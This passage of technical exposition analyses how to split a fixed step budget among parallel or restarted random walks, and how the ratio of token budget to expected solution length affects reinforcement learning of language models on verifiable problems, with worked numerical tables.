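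If the total budget is fixed, more runs mean fewer steps for each. *Efficiency of Parallel and Restart Exploration Strategies in Model Free Stochastic Simulations* (Garcia, Bermolen and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off for random walks that have to reach a distant target but tend to drift away from it. The few walks that reach the target usually do so at about the same speed, v. A walk that has run for much longer than the starting distance to the target divided by v has probably drifted too far away to succeed, so its remaining steps are better used for a new walk.

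For a target at distance x and a total budget of B steps split equally among N walks, the N walks are provably N times as likely to succeed as one if each has more than x/v steps. If each has fewer, the probability becomes vanishingly small by comparison. Both results hold in the limit of large x, with B growing in proportion to x. The best number of walks is therefore the largest N for which B/N exceeds x/v.

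Suppose a walk moves one step towards the target with probability 0.4 and one step away with probability 0.6. A successful walk then has a typical speed of 0.2, so it takes about 100 steps to reach a target 20 steps away. With a budget of 1,000 steps, the rule gives nine walks.

| Number of walks | Steps per walk | Probability that at least one reaches the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0003 |
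| 9 | 111 | about 0.0018 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.0000005 |

Nine walks are only about six times as likely to succeed as one, because many successful walks take longer than 111 steps when the target is this close. With 50 walks, a walk can reach the target only by moving towards it at every step.

These walks don't learn, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a learning agent. If five R-MAX agents with m = 10 split a budget of 3,400 steps in the 40-state chain, each would explore only about 15 states and none would succeed. For the ε-greedy agent in the corridor, splitting the budget hardly changes its chance of reaching state 5, because it keeps returning to the start anyway, but parallel runs would finish sooner.

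Garcia and colleagues also study walks that restart from promising positions instead of from the beginning. In an idealised model, this can increase the probability of success exponentially. Restarting requires a simulator or some other way to place the agent in those positions.

### Budgets for training language models

A related question arises when developers train a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out its reasoning in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and earns a reward if it finds the correct answer within a token budget B. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, relate the speed of learning to the relative budget

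ξ = B/E[T],

where T is the number of tokens the model needs to reach its first correct solution before training. The reward is B − T + 1 if the model solves the problem in time and 0 otherwise, so earlier solutions earn more.

They distinguish three regimes. Suppose T follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1,000 tokens, so an attempt succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−ξ).

| Regime | Example budget | ξ | Attempts that succeed | Effect on learning |
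|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient | 100 tokens | 0.1 | 10% | Few attempts contain anything to learn from |
| Balanced | 1,000 tokens | 1 | 63% | Learning needs the fewest samples |
| Ample | 5,000 tokens | 5 | 99% | Learning is stable, but each round adds less |

The theory builds on a bound for how far the trained model falls short of the best policy that stays close to the original one. With n samples, this shortfall is at most proportional to B/(c·n), where c is the probability that an attempt earns well above the model's average reward. c approaches zero as ξ does, so the number of samples needed grows without limit.

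Wachi and colleagues found that standard language models learned most efficiently on reasoning benchmarks, and reached their highest final performance, when ξ was between 1.5 and 2. In the exponential example, 78 to 86 percent of attempts would succeed at those values. They also cite earlier experiments in which training worked best on problems that the model solved about half the time, which corresponds to ξ = 0.69 in this example. A few very long attempts would widen the gap between the two recommended budgets, because they raise E[T] without changing the budget at which half the attempts succeed.

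Developers can estimate ξ before training by letting the model attempt each problem many times, whereas computing the effective horizon requires a full table of the environment. But E[T] is hard to measure if some attempts run very long. If even 1 percent of attempts would never reach a solution, E[T] is infinite and ξ is zero, no matter how quickly the other attempts succeed. Wachi and colleagues exclude such problems from the theory.

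The relative budget ξ also changes during training. E[T] falls as the model improves, and Wachi and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case, ξ grows linearly with the number of training rounds. A problem that starts in the balanced regime therefore moves towards the ample regime, where further training on it brings less improvement.
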